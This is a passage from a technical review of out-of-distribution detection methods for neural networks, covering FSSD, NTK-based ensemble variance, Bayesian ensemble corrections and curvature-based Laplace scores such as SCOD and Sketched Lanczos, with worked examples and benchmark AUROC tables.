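With two training examples from different classes, the directions of the pulls also matter. Suppose the pulls are +5 and −5 along one axis. An input with kernel values 0.9 and 0.1 moves 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 units. An input with kernel values 0.5 and 0.5 does not move, although its total similarity to the training data is the same. It might be an ordinary image on the border between the two classes. Huang and colleagues criticise softmax-confidence detectors for confusing ambiguous images with OOD ones, but their own formula can produce the same error. The cancellation is exact only when the pulls are opposite.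 If they are at right angles, the ambiguous input moves about 3.5 units.

### The algorithm

Finding F* requires neither the initial weights nor any training data. Huang and colleagues treat uniform noise as the most extreme kind of OOD input and use it to locate the cluster. For each layer k of the trained network, the algorithm

1. generates images whose pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 1, and averages their features to obtain F*ₖ;
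2. shifts the test image slightly in the direction that increases its distance, x̃ₖ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ‖Fₖ(x) − F*ₖ‖);
3. computes the distance dₖ = ‖Fₖ(x̃ₖ) − F*ₖ‖.

The final score is the weighted sum Σₖ αₖdₖ. The shift, which follows ODIN, is optional. If noise is not a meaningful input, the average feature of some known OOD examples can replace F*ₖ.

The derivation measures distance from where the features started, but the algorithm measures it from where the features of noise end up after training. The two distances agree if the noise features hardly move. The detector can still work if they move, as long as the features of other OOD inputs move the same way, because subtracting the noise features removes any movement common to all inputs. This matters for images because the limiting kernel of a ReLU network stays well above zero for any two images with non-negative pixel values. OOD inputs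 therefore only need kernel values similar to those of noise, which is a weaker requirement than values near zero.

The weights αₖ come from a logistic regression on a validation set with 1,000 images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets. Huang and colleagues used the same set to choose ε. The regression is therefore fitted to examples of the same shift that the detector must later identify. It can give a negative weight to a layer where the OOD features lie farther from F* than the ID features, so a high score for the combination does not prove that the features cluster in every layer.

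### Results on seven benchmarks

Six of the benchmarks pair one ID dataset with one OOD dataset. The ImageNet dogs benchmark trains a ResNet-34 on 50,000 images from 50 classes of dog and uses other ImageNet pictures as OOD inputs. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and its OOD images are those labelled "blurry". IJB-C contains video frames of faces, generally of lower quality than the MS-1M photographs. In the genome benchmark, a recurrent network classifies DNA sequences from bacteria in the earlier part of a dataset, and the OOD sequences come from the later part. The figures are AUROC in per cent:

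| ID data | OOD data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | FSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 77.3 | 96.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet dogs | ImageNet non-dogs | 88.5 | 90.8 | 83.3 | 93.1 |
| CelebA, not blurry | CelebA, blurry | 71.7 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| MS-1M | IJB-C | 60.0 | 61.3 | 82.5 | 86.7 |
| Genomes before 2011 | Genomes after 2016 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 70.4 | 74.8 |

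The Mahalanobis detector is the fairest comparison because it also combined layers, shifted the input and used the same validation images. FSSD beat it by ten points on the dogs but by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On the dogs, the closest competitor was outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give uniform probabilities on an extra set of outliers. It reached an AUROC of 92.5%. At a threshold with an 80% true-positive rate, its false-positive rate was 7.9%, lower than FSSD's 10.2%.

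Huang and colleagues conclude that FSSD's advantage grows with the size of the training set. Its lead over the best competitor is about four points on each of the last three benchmarks, which have the largest training sets. But the FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 benchmarks leave almost no room for improvement, because the Mahalanobis detector already scores above 99% on them. The two large face benchmarks also mainly test image quality, so the effect of training set size cannot be separated from the effect of the type of shift in these results.

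Dog and non-dog pictures had similar distances in the early layers and separated only in the deeper ones, whereas CIFAR-10 images and SVHN house numbers separated in every layer. Huang and colleagues explain that early layers respond to low-level image statistics, which all ImageNet pictures share, while deeper layers respond more to what the picture shows. Each layer has its own kernel Θ and therefore its own measure of similarity. The detector's success on SVHN may depend a good deal on differences in colour and texture unrelated to the new classes.

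The seventh benchmark tests covariate shift alone. Huang and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested whether detectors could flag the same kind of pictures after 16 types of corruption, such as noise and JPEG artefacts, at five levels of severity. FSSD had the highest average AUROC at every level, and its score varied least between corruptions. In a separate experiment, they added mild noise to both the ID and OOD test images, and FSSD still separated the two groups, while other detectors got worse.

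The threshold helps reconcile these two findings. AUROC in the second experiment compares ID and OOD images with the same amount of noise, so it does not fall if all the distances shrink together. A deployed detector, however, has a fixed threshold, usually chosen on clean images. If corruption brings ID images closer to F*, as the first experiment suggests, that detector will begin to reject noisy images of familiar objects.

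### Which steps need a fixed kernel

The equation for the speed of a feature holds at any width, with whatever kernel the network has at that moment, and so does its sum over time. Only the final formula, with a single Θ outside the sum, assumes the kernel regime. Without that assumption, the features of an OOD input move little if the pulls on them remain weak or cancel throughout training. A small kernel value at the start or end of training is not enough, since the kernel changes in between. Momentum, weight decay and large steps would add further terms to the equation.

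When all layers are very wide and the network is in the kernel regime, the hidden features hardly change relative to their size, so training would not pull the ID features clear of the initial cluster. The formula avoids this problem only if the feature vector stays low-dimensional while the layers below it widen. The digits' large movements in LeNet are therefore better evidence for the general equation than for the fixed-kernel version. On a poster about the method, Huang and colleagues listed studying different phases of training, in light of newer NTK results, as future work.

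The cluster can also be explained without the NTK. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) rotated MNIST digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 images by increasing amounts. Larger shifts weakened the signal in the network's later layers. Trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of shifted inputs had a smaller share of their length in those directions. Such features shrink from layer to layer until the bias terms, which are the same for every input, dominate the output, and this would also bring OOD features together.

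According to the kernel derivation, the cluster should be near the starting point, while Kang and colleagues say its location depends on the trained biases. The clothing images in LeNet did stay near their starting point, which fits the kernel derivation. The benchmark results don't show which explanation is right, because the algorithm uses noise to locate the cluster after training and would work in either case.

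### Large inputs and shared features

Huang and colleagues limit their claim to OOD inputs "with bounded norms", meaning inputs whose length stays within some limit. In a bias-free ReLU network, multiplying an input by ten also multiplies its kernel values by ten. If the input with a kernel value of 0.1 in the earlier example were scaled this way, its kernel value would be 1. It would move 5 units, more than the familiar input's 4.5, and so look more normal. Images meet the condition because pixel values have a maximum, but sensor readings without a fixed range may not.

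Even within the limit, an input's length affects the score. Darkening an image reduces its kernel values, which tends to leave its features nearer the starting point. A detector based on posterior variance accepts dark OOD images, whereas with FSSD the greater risk is rejecting dark ID images.

Shared features are a more serious problem. A wolf shown to a dog-breed classifier activates many features that the classifier learned from dogs. If the wolf's kernel values with the huskies are around 0.9, its features move almost as far as a husky's, and FSSD accepts it. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the extreme case, feature collapse, in which some OOD inputs have the same features as ID inputs. No score computed from those features alone can separate them. Combining layers helps only if an earlier layer still distinguishes the inputs.

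FSSD also ignores a feature's direction from F*. Suppose F* is at the origin and the training classes lie at (5, 0) and (0, 5). An OOD input at (−5, 0) has no training features near it, yet it gets the same score as a typical training image. A nearest-neighbour detector using plain distances would flag it. The risk has some empirical support, since Kang and colleagues found that adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network, do not follow the usual pattern.

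### Evidence from 2025

Recent re-tests of FSSD are rare, and it did poorly in the one by Kahya, Yavuz and colleagues (2025), *FOODER*. They used radar to recognise one man's face and treated six other men as OOD. On a ResNet-34 trained only on the first man's data, FSSD reached an AUROC of 61.9%, compared with 85.2% for the Mahalanobis detector. It was also much slower than MSP, taking 948 seconds rather than 63 to process about 126,000 test frames. Kahya and colleagues were promoting their own detector, which scored 94.1%. Their network had only one class to learn, and both MSP and ODIN performed at chance on it, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary classifiers, but it does show that FSSD's lead over the Mahalanobis detector can reverse.

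Müller and Hein (2025) did not evaluate FSSD in *Mahalanobis++*, but their study of 44 ImageNet models bears on its premise. Earlier work had found that OOD inputs usually have shorter feature vectors than ID inputs. Müller and Hein show that this does not hold in general, and that in some pretrained models the OOD features are longer. Long vectors can still lie close together, so OOD features may cluster in these models too, but the shrinking described by Kang and colleagues could not be the cause. *BootOOD* (2025) reports clearly shorter features for OOD images than for ID images on CIFAR-100, in a network whose training explicitly encourages that gap.

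## Ensemble disagreement explained by the kernel

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines the ensemble's prediction as the average of its members' predictions. The variance between members can serve as an OOD score, since networks that all fit the training data should agree near that data but may differ elsewhere. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimates, but adds that their advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. For very wide networks, the NTK gives a formula for how much the members disagree at each input.

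### The variance of an infinitely wide ensemble

Write q(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ for the row of N numbers that weights the training examples in kernel regression. The prediction after training then splits into two parts:

f(x) = q(x) Y + [f₀(x) − q(x) f₀(X)]

At infinite width the kernel is the same for every random initialization, so all members share q(x) and the first part. They differ only in the bracket, which depends on the initial function f₀. At a training input, q(x) gives that example weight 1 and the others weight 0, so the bracket is zero and all members agree. If every kernel value between x and the training inputs is zero, the bracket equals f₀(x), and the members disagree exactly as much as they did before training.

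The initial functions of infinitely wide networks have the NNGP kernel K as their covariance. The variance of the bracket is therefore

V(x) = K(x, x) − 2 q(x) K(X, x) + q(x) K(X, X) q(x)ᵀ

Like the posterior variance, the ensemble's disagreement does not depend on the labels Y, and in a bias-free ReLU network it falls when an image gets darker.

In this formula, the kernel K describes the initial functions, and the kernel Θ, through q(x), describes how training changes them. A Gaussian-process posterior variance uses one kernel for both purposes. The ensemble variance reduces to a posterior variance only if K and Θ are multiples of each other, which they generally aren't when all layers are trained. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) concludes that a standard wide ensemble has no Bayesian interpretation.

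A small example shows the difference. Take a bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer, a single training input of length one, and test inputs of the same length at various angles to it:

| Angle | Posterior variance with K | Ensemble variance | Posterior variance with Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.429 | 0.442 | 1.173 |
| 90° | 0.899 | 0.924 | 1.949 |
| 130° | 0.996 | 1.011 | 1.994 |

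Before training, the ensemble variance is 1 at every angle. Training raises it slightly at 130 degrees, which conditioning a Gaussian process on data can never do. The initial outputs at the two inputs are still positively correlated at that angle, but the tangent kernel is negative, so the correction from training has the wrong sign and increases the variance.

The variances in the last column are much larger, but all three columns rank the four inputs in the same order. AUROC depends only on ranking, so in this example a Bayesian ensemble would make more uncertain predictions but would not detect out-of-distribution inputs any better.

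### The Bayesian correction

The mismatch arises because the NTK includes contributions from the hidden layers' gradients, while the variance of the initial function includes only the last layer's contribution. Training only the last layer removes the mismatch, because Θ then equals K and the ensemble samples from the NNGP posterior. However, this leaves the hidden layers as random feature extractors.

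He and colleagues instead add the missing variance to the initial function. Each member's output gets an extra term that training never changes:

δ(x) = φ₀(x) · θ*

Here φ₀(x) is the gradient feature at the member's initial weights, and θ* is a second, independent draw of initial weights with the last layer's entries set to zero. At infinite width, this term raises the covariance of the initial function from K to Θ. It doesn't change the gradients with respect to the trained weights, so the network trains with the same kernel. The variance between trained members becomes the Gaussian-process posterior variance with Θ in place of K. The term adds little computation. To allow for noisy targets, the method also adds random noise to each member's targets and penalizes the distance between the weights and their initial values.

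He et al. prove that, with infinitely many members, the corrected ensemble has at least as much variance as the standard one, which has at least as much as an ensemble with only the last layer trained. The table above follows this order. They first tested the prediction on a one-dimensional curve with 20 training points in two clusters. Of the finite-network ensembles they compared, only the corrected one matched the analytic posterior, and the others were too confident away from the clusters.

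The evidence on real data is mixed. In a regression on flight delays, the correction made predictions slightly worse for flights soon after the training period and better for much later ones. For ten-member ensembles trained on MNIST, He and colleagues mixed the test digits with NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, and counted every prediction on a letter as an error. Among predictions with confidence above 60%, the corrected ensemble's error rate was more than 15 percentage points lower than the alternatives'. Its error rate on the digits alone was about 0.2 percentage points higher. They had already rescaled each ensemble's confidence using held-out digits, so the gain did not come simply from lowering confidence everywhere.

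For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN images added, the same comparison showed no clear difference. Results also depended on how the targets were scaled relative to the kernel. He and colleagues found that changing this scaling could improve ID performance while worsening OOD performance, or the reverse. Their main OOD results use error at a given confidence instead of AUROC, so they do not establish whether the corrected variance is better for ranking images.

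### Noise in the initial kernel

At finite width, the kernel at initialization also varies between members, and so do the weights in q(x). Kobayashi and colleagues separated this kernel noise from the noise in the initial function. Let q_θ(x) be the row computed from one member's own kernel and q̄(x) the row computed from the average kernel. A linearized member then predicts

f(x) = f₀(x) + q̄(x)(Y − f₀(X)) + [q_θ(x) − q̄(x)](Y − f₀(X))

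The last term vanishes as the network becomes infinitely wide. Multiplying it out gives one piece in which kernel noise acts on the labels and another in which it acts on the initial outputs. The variance between members is approximately the sum of five terms:

| Term | Source | Behaviour as the width h grows |
|---|---|---|
| V_a | noise in the initial function, with the average kernel | approaches the infinite-width variance |
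| V_c | kernel noise acting on the labels | shrinks as 1/h |
| V_i | kernel noise acting on the initial outputs | shrinks as 1/h |
| V_cor | correlation between the two parts of the prediction | shrinks as 1/h |
| V_res | remainder | shrinks as 1/h² |

If V_c is 0.08 at a width of 128, for example, it should be about 0.01 at a width of 1,024, while V_a should hardly change. V_c also makes the variance depend on the labels, which it does not in the infinite-width formula. Doubling every target would quadruple V_c and leave V_a unchanged.

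The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, with an informal extension to deeper ones. A few random initializations give a nearly singular kernel matrix, and including them in the average makes the exact finite-width variance infinite. The approximation leaves out these cases, which become rarer as width increases. Kobayashi and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 linearized networks, each on 100 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and found the predicted 1/h decline for V_c and V_i at several depths. In a two-dimensional example, V_a followed the distance to the training points and V_c followed the angle to them, so the two noise sources can flag different inputs.

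Kobayashi and colleagues argue that V_c and V_i can remain visible after ordinary nonlinear training, even though such training changes the kernel. They observed, but did not prove, that the kernel changes by an amount proportional to 1/h. If so, the effect of nonlinear training on the variance shrinks at least as fast as V_c and V_i, though it would still hide finer corrections of order 1/h². In their MNIST tests, the ratio of the nonlinear effect to these kernel-noise terms stayed bounded as the width grew.

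Two changes to an ensemble isolate the noise sources:

- **Centring** subtracts each member's initial function, so the network trains on f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀). Every member starts with an output of zero. In the linearized case only kernel noise remains, and the variance is V_c. At infinite width, centred members would all make the same predictions.
- **Sharing one initialization** gives every member the same starting weights θ_c, and hence the same initial kernel. Each member subtracts their common starting function and adds a different untrained network, giving f(x, θ) − f(x, θ_c) + f(x, θ₀). Only the noise in the initial function remains, as in V_a.

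### Detection results from 2022

Kobayashi and colleagues applied both changes to ordinary networks trained on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets with a squared-error loss. Each ensemble had five members. LSUN and iSUN contain photographs of scenes, EMNIST handwritten letters and KMNIST handwritten Japanese characters. The figures are AUROC in per cent:

| ID data and network | OOD data | Standard | Centred | Shared initialization |
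|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | SVHN | 55.7 | 55.4 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | LSUN | 88.4 | 79.1 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | iSUN | 86.4 | 78.1 | 84.5 |
| MNIST, fully connected | FashionMNIST | 97.4 | 92.4 | 98.8 |
| MNIST, fully connected | EMNIST | 93.0 | 87.3 | 94.3 |
| MNIST, fully connected | KMNIST | 99.1 | 96.2 | 99.5 |

Removing the kernel noise improved detection on every OOD set for MNIST but worsened it on every set for CIFAR-10. With SVHN as the OOD set, the CIFAR-10 ensemble did worse than chance, so its members tended to disagree more about CIFAR-10 images than about SVHN images. This may be partly because the variance depends on input length and SVHN images have less contrast. Centring lowered the CIFAR-10 ensemble's score by nine points on LSUN but hardly at all on SVHN. These networks were also weak classifiers, and the standard CIFAR-10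 ensemble labelled only 62.7% of the test images correctly.

A larger WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 did much better. With eight members and cross-entropy loss, the standard ensemble reached an AUROC of 90.0% on SVHN, 89.1% on LSUN and 83.0% on CIFAR-100. Centring changed these figures by less than half a point, and sharing the initialization lowered them by less than one point. With a squared-error loss, the standard ensemble reached 86.3% on SVHN, and centring raised this to 88.0%. Kobayashi and colleagues describe centring as a significant advantage on most OOD sets, but they used a lenient criterion, p < 0.2.

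The experiments show that noise at initialization can affect which inputs an ensemble flags. The larger network differs from the small one in architecture, loss and accuracy, so the experiments do not establish that the decomposition explains why the larger network detects SVHN better. The paper does not claim competitive detection, or that its assumptions hold for the WideResNet.

### Do trained networks match kernel regression?

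The variance formulas depend on the equivalence between trained wide networks and kernel regression. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested that equivalence on simulated data in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. In each of 50 trials, they generated 1,000 inputs with 15 dimensions, scaled them to length one, and drew the targets from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. They used two thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The networks had one or two hidden layers of 10,000 units each and were trained by stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate for 3,000 or 6,000 epochs.

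The root-mean-square error was 0.207 for the network with one hidden layer and 0.192 for the one with two. Regression with the matching NTK had an error of about 0.063 at both depths. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between neural networks and NTK regression does not hold well in practice.

The theory allows for part of the gap, because a single network's prediction contains a random remainder, f₀(x) − q(x)f₀(X), in addition to the common part q(x)Y that kernel regression gives. This remainder is too small to explain the whole gap. Because the targets came from the NTK without noise, the squared error of the matching regression is, on average, the posterior variance with Θ. The ordering proved by He and colleagues implies that the remainder's variance cannot exceed this posterior variance if the network has the same kernel and the corresponding initial scale. The remainder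 could therefore raise the error from 0.063 to at most about 0.063 × √2 ≈ 0.09, well short of 0.2.

Incomplete training is another possible cause. The theory assumes that training continues until the network fits every target, but some patterns in the data take a very long time to learn because the corresponding eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are tiny. He et al. also mention this possible convergence problem. The experiment is good evidence that these networks did not end at the kernel solution, but it does not show which assumption failed.

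Liu and colleagues also found that regression with the NNGP kernel was about as accurate as regression with the NTK. They argue that this should be impossible if the equivalence holds, since the NNGP describes untrained networks. That argument is weak because NNGP regression does use the training targets, and it corresponds to a wide network with only its last layer trained. Two different kernels can also make similar errors on the same data.

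Kobayashi and colleagues compared OOD detection by linearized and ordinary ensembles, using 1,000 training images. Linearized convolutional ensembles had an AUROC of 53.2% on SVHN and 80.9% on LSUN, compared with 51.6% and 78.9% for ensembles trained with ordinary gradient descent. For ensembles trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST, the AUROC was 96.2% with linearization and 97.1% without it. The linearized networks therefore predicted detection performance fairly well in this setting, although similar AUROCs do not prove that the two ensembles flagged the same images.

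If a trained network does not match kernel regression, the derivation still applies to ensembles of linearized networks, but the formula for V(x) may incorrectly predict where the members of an ordinary ensemble disagree. Disagreement can still be a useful score, because computing it requires only the members' predictions. It may also have other causes. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes the success of deep ensembles to their members learning substantially different functions, which can happen outside the kernel regime.

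Training networks from different random initializations does not ensure that their predictions will differ. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that the part of the uncertainty due to disagreement fell almost to zero in ensembles of graph neural networks. The ensembles' modest gains came mainly from more stable and accurate predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

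### Ensemble variance from a single network

Training many networks takes a lot of compute, and a small ensemble gives a poor estimate of the variance across networks. For one Gaussian output, the standard error of the variance estimate is about 38% of the true variance with 15 members and 100% with three. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart et al., 2025) estimates the variance of an infinite ensemble with one additional network.

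Their target is the corrected variance of He and colleagues, not that of a standard ensemble. The difficult part is the term Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x), which the formula subtracts from the prior variance Θ(x, x). This term has the same form as a kernel-regression prediction, with the kernel values Θ(X, x) in place of the labels. In the kernel regime, a network whose outputs start near zero and which learns to predict each training input's similarity to x will therefore output this term when given x. In the earlier example with one training input, the similarity at 45 degrees is 1.286. The regression predicts 1.286²/2 = 0.827, and subtracting this from the prior variance of 2 gives 1.173, as in the table.

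A separate training run for every test image would be impractical. Zanger and colleagues therefore train one network g(x, c) on many pairs, where c is a second input that indicates which similarities to predict. For a new image they set both inputs to that image and compute

V(x) ≈ Θ(x, x) − g(x, x)

The result is exact only under strong assumptions, and the practical version departs further from them. Training on many values of c at once can make the regressions interfere with one another. The similarities also use only the last-layer gradients of a random network, so in a wide network they approximate the NNGP kernel instead of the full NTK.

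Zanger and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, FashionMNIST, KMNIST and NotMNIST. Each dataset served in turn as ID data, with the other three and a perturbed copy of itself as OOD data. The averages over ten random seeds, in per cent, were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 3 | 92.3 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 94.0 |
| Random network distillation | 94.4 |
| Contextual similarity distillation | 96.6 |
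| The same, with altered training images as additional values of c | 98.2 |
| The same, with unlabelled images from the OOD data as additional values of c | 98.6 |

Random network distillation trains one network to imitate a fixed random network on the training data and uses the remaining error as the score. It also beat the ensemble of 15, so the new method is not alone in outperforming that ensemble. Some of the improvement may come from avoiding the sampling error of a small ensemble.

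The methods in the last two rows are less comparable because they use extra information about the shifts. The altered training images include changes in brightness and contrast, as does the perturbed OOD set. Even for the basic version, Zanger and colleagues chose the learning rate by AUROC with FashionMNIST as ID data and the other datasets as OOD data, although they tuned the competing methods the same way. All the images were small and greyscale, so the results do not show whether the method can separate closely related classes of colour photographs.

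*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) uses the NTK to analyse how neural networks and deep ensembles behave. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) builds an ensemble of linearized models around one trained network. For certain loss functions, these models are samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process whose kernel is the trained network's NTK.

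## Gradients weighted by the curvature of the training loss

Many settings of a network's weights near the trained ones fit the training data almost equally well, but they may give different outputs for an unfamiliar input. Linearizing the network around its trained weights gives a formula for the size of these differences, so there is no need to train an ensemble.

### The variance of a linearized trained network

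Let θ̂ be the trained weights, g(x) the gradient feature of an input x at those weights, and G the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the N training inputs. Suppose that training has minimized half the squared error. In the linearized network, moving the weights by d away from θ̂ then raises the training loss by

½ Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) · d)² = ½ dᵀ GGᵀ d

The matrix GGᵀ therefore describes the curvature of the loss. A direction d is flat if it is at right angles to every training gradient, because moving along it does not change the loss. When many training gradients point along d, even a small move makes the fit much worse, so the direction is sharp.

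The Laplace approximation treats weights with a lower loss as more probable. For targets with a noise variance of 1, it gives the weights a Gaussian distribution centred on θ̂ with covariance (GGᵀ + αI)⁻¹. The positive constant α comes from a prior on the weights and keeps the variance finite in flat directions. A move d changes the linearized output by g(x) · d, so the variance of the output is

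V(x) = g(x)ᵀ (GGᵀ + αI)⁻¹ g(x)

The weights vary much more in flat directions than in sharp ones, so V(x) is large when g(x) has a large component in directions that the training gradients lack. The Mahalanobis detector uses a similar formula, but with activations instead of gradients and distances measured from class means.

An equivalent formula uses only NTK entries. The Woodbury identity replaces the inverse of a matrix with one row per parameter by the inverse of a matrix with one row per training input:

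(GGᵀ + αI)⁻¹ = (1/α) [I − G (GᵀG + αI)⁻¹ Gᵀ]

The product GᵀG contains the inner products of the training gradients, so it is the kernel matrix Θ(X, X). Likewise, g(x)ᵀG is the row Θ(x, X). Substituting both gives

V(x) = (1/α) [Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) (Θ(X, X) + αI)⁻¹ Θ(X, x)]

The bracket is a Gaussian-process posterior variance with noise variance α, and its kernel is the NTK of the trained network.

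This use of the final kernel does not require the kernel regime, because the derivation only considers small changes to the final weights. For the same reason, V(x) does not measure disagreement between networks trained to distant solutions, which an ensemble can capture.

With a cross-entropy loss, each training gradient also gets a weight that depends on the predicted probabilities. For two classes and one logit, the weight is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. If two training images have equally long gradients, one with p = 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.99. The weighted matrix is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix. For the usual losses, it equals the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the network's parameters alter its predicted probabilities.

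### A familiar direction that looks unseen

For example, suppose a network has three parameters, two training inputs with gradients (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and α = 1. Then GGᵀ has 9, 1 and 0 on its diagonal, and V(x) multiplies the squares of the three gradient components by 1/10, 1/2 and 1. Test inputs with unit gradients along the three axes therefore score 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The kernel formula gives the same scores. For the gradient (1, 0, 0), the kernel values with the training inputs are 3 and 0, so the score is 1 − 3²/(9 + 1) = 0.1.

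The training gradient of length 3 has the same effect as nine training gradients of length 1. The first direction is therefore common in the training data, the second is rare, and the third is absent.

Large networks have too many directions to store, so practical methods keep only the sharpest. Some also drop the weighting by curvature. They remove the part of g(x) that lies in the stored directions and use the squared length of the rest as the score. The table compares these choices:

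| Gradient of the test input | All directions, weighted | Top direction only, weighted | All directions, unweighted | Top direction only, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the score uses only the top direction, the second input gets the same score as the third, even though the second input's gradient exactly matches a training gradient. The same can happen to any ID input whose class or appearance is rare in the training data.

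All four scores also grow with the square of the gradient's length. In the first column, an input with gradient (4, 0, 0) scores 1.6, more than the unit gradient in the direction that never occurred in training.

### Finding the sharp directions

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduced a method called SCOD to estimate these directions. One of its test networks, TaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from camera images. TaxiNet has 11.2 million weights, so its curvature matrix has about 125 trillion entries.

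In terms of the eigenvalues λⱼ and eigenvectors uⱼ of the curvature matrix, the variance is

V(x) = (1/α) [‖g(x)‖² − Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + α) · (uⱼ · g(x))²]

Each term of the sum removes part of the uncertainty. If λⱼ is much smaller than α, the term is close to zero and SCOD can leave it out. Earlier studies had found that the eigenvalues of trained networks fall off quickly, so a small number k of eigenvectors may be enough. To find them, SCOD makes a single pass through the training data:

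1. For each training input, it computes the gradients of the outputs.
2. It multiplies that input's contribution to the curvature matrix by two sets of random vectors, without forming the matrix itself.
3. It adds the products to running totals, known as a sketch, and discards the gradients.
4. After the last input, it recovers the top k eigenvectors and eigenvalues from the sketch.

To keep k directions, the recommended sketch needs at least 6k + 4 vectors, each with one number per weight. For TaxiNet, Sharma and colleagues kept seven directions, which required 46 vectors, about 500 million numbers in total. Processing 30,000 training images took less than 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

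Leaving out terms of the sum can only raise the score. Sharma and colleagues regard this as the safer error, since an underconfident system is less dangerous than an overconfident one. But detection depends on how the scores rank inputs, and the error is largest for inputs whose gradients lie in familiar directions that the sketch has dropped. Overestimating the uncertainty of these inputs will cause more false alarms.

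Another weakness of SCOD's score for classifiers is that an overconfident prediction can make an OOD input look normal. The score estimates how much the predicted probabilities would change if the weights varied, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two classes and one logit, this is proportional to p(1 − p)V(x). Suppose an OOD input has V(x) = 1 but p = 0.999, while a familiar but ambiguous input has V(x) = 0.1 and p = 0.5. Their scores are 0.001 and 0.025, so the OOD input looks far more normal. The factor p(1 − p) makes the score depend indirectly on the output's uncertainty, although Sharma and colleagues note that the score does not use that uncertainty directly.

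### Compressing the directions

Even with the sketch, storing k directions for a network with p parameters takes kp numbers. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) compresses each direction as soon as it is computed.

The method starts with the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the curvature matrix and, at each step, keeps only the part of the result perpendicular to the previous vectors. After k steps, the vectors approximately span the k sharpest directions. Backpropagation can multiply a vector by the curvature matrix without storing the matrix. In exact arithmetic the algorithm needs only its last three vectors, but rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular. The usual remedy compares each new vector with all the earlier ones, which requires storing all k vectors at full length.

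Miani and colleagues let the rounding errors build up and correct them at the end. They shorten each new vector to s numbers by flipping the signs of random entries, applying a Fourier transform and keeping s random entries of the result. This approximately preserves lengths and angles. After the last step they make the shortened vectors orthogonal. Their main theorem shows that orthogonalizing the shortened vectors gives almost the same score as shortening vectors that are already orthogonal. To score a test input, they shorten its gradient in the same way and find the part that lies in the stored directions. The score is the squared length of the full gradient minus the squared length of this part.

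The method stores at most 4p + s(k + 1) numbers while building this summary and p + s(k + 1) at test time. With p = 4 million parameters, k = 100 directions and s = 10,000, building the summary takes about 17 million numbers, while the full-length directions would take 400 million. For one output, the error grows roughly as √(k/s), which is 10% in this example. The required s grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters, so the savings increase with network size.

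### Detection results for both methods

SCOD did well on regression tasks, where a network has no class probabilities to serve as a simple baseline. Sharma and colleagues trained a network to predict the quality of red wines, and SCOD separated these from white wines with an AUROC of 96.6%, compared with 87.0% for an ensemble of five networks. Another network estimated the angle of a rotated handwritten "2", with other digits and unfamiliar angles as OOD inputs. Here SCOD reached 90.9% and the ensemble 78.8%. On TaxiNet, where the training images came from clear mornings, SCOD detected the covariate shift to cloudy weather or later times of day with an AUROC of 99.5%.

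Classification was harder for SCOD. With the first five classes of CIFAR-10 as ID data and Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, it scored above 90% but did worse than the entropy of the softmax probabilities. It improved when Sharma and colleagues applied it only to the last 15% of the layers. They suspect that early layers represent generic features common to most natural images. The restriction also freed enough memory to keep 30 directions instead of 12, which may explain part of the gain. But in a separate test with a fixed number of directions, an intermediate share of the layers worked best on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet.

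Miani and colleagues compared several methods at a test-time memory budget of three times the parameter count. That leaves room for only about three full-length directions or three ensemble members. Low-rank Laplace in the table below keeps the sharpest directions at full length and weights them by curvature. Diagonal Laplace keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, so it treats every parameter separately. The figures are AUROC in per cent:

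| ID data and parameters | OOD data | Sketched Lanczos | Low-rank Laplace | Diagonal Laplace | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 15,000 | FashionMNIST | 26 | 27 | 94 | 94 |
| FashionMNIST, 40,000 | MNIST | 94 | 80 | 68 | 92 |
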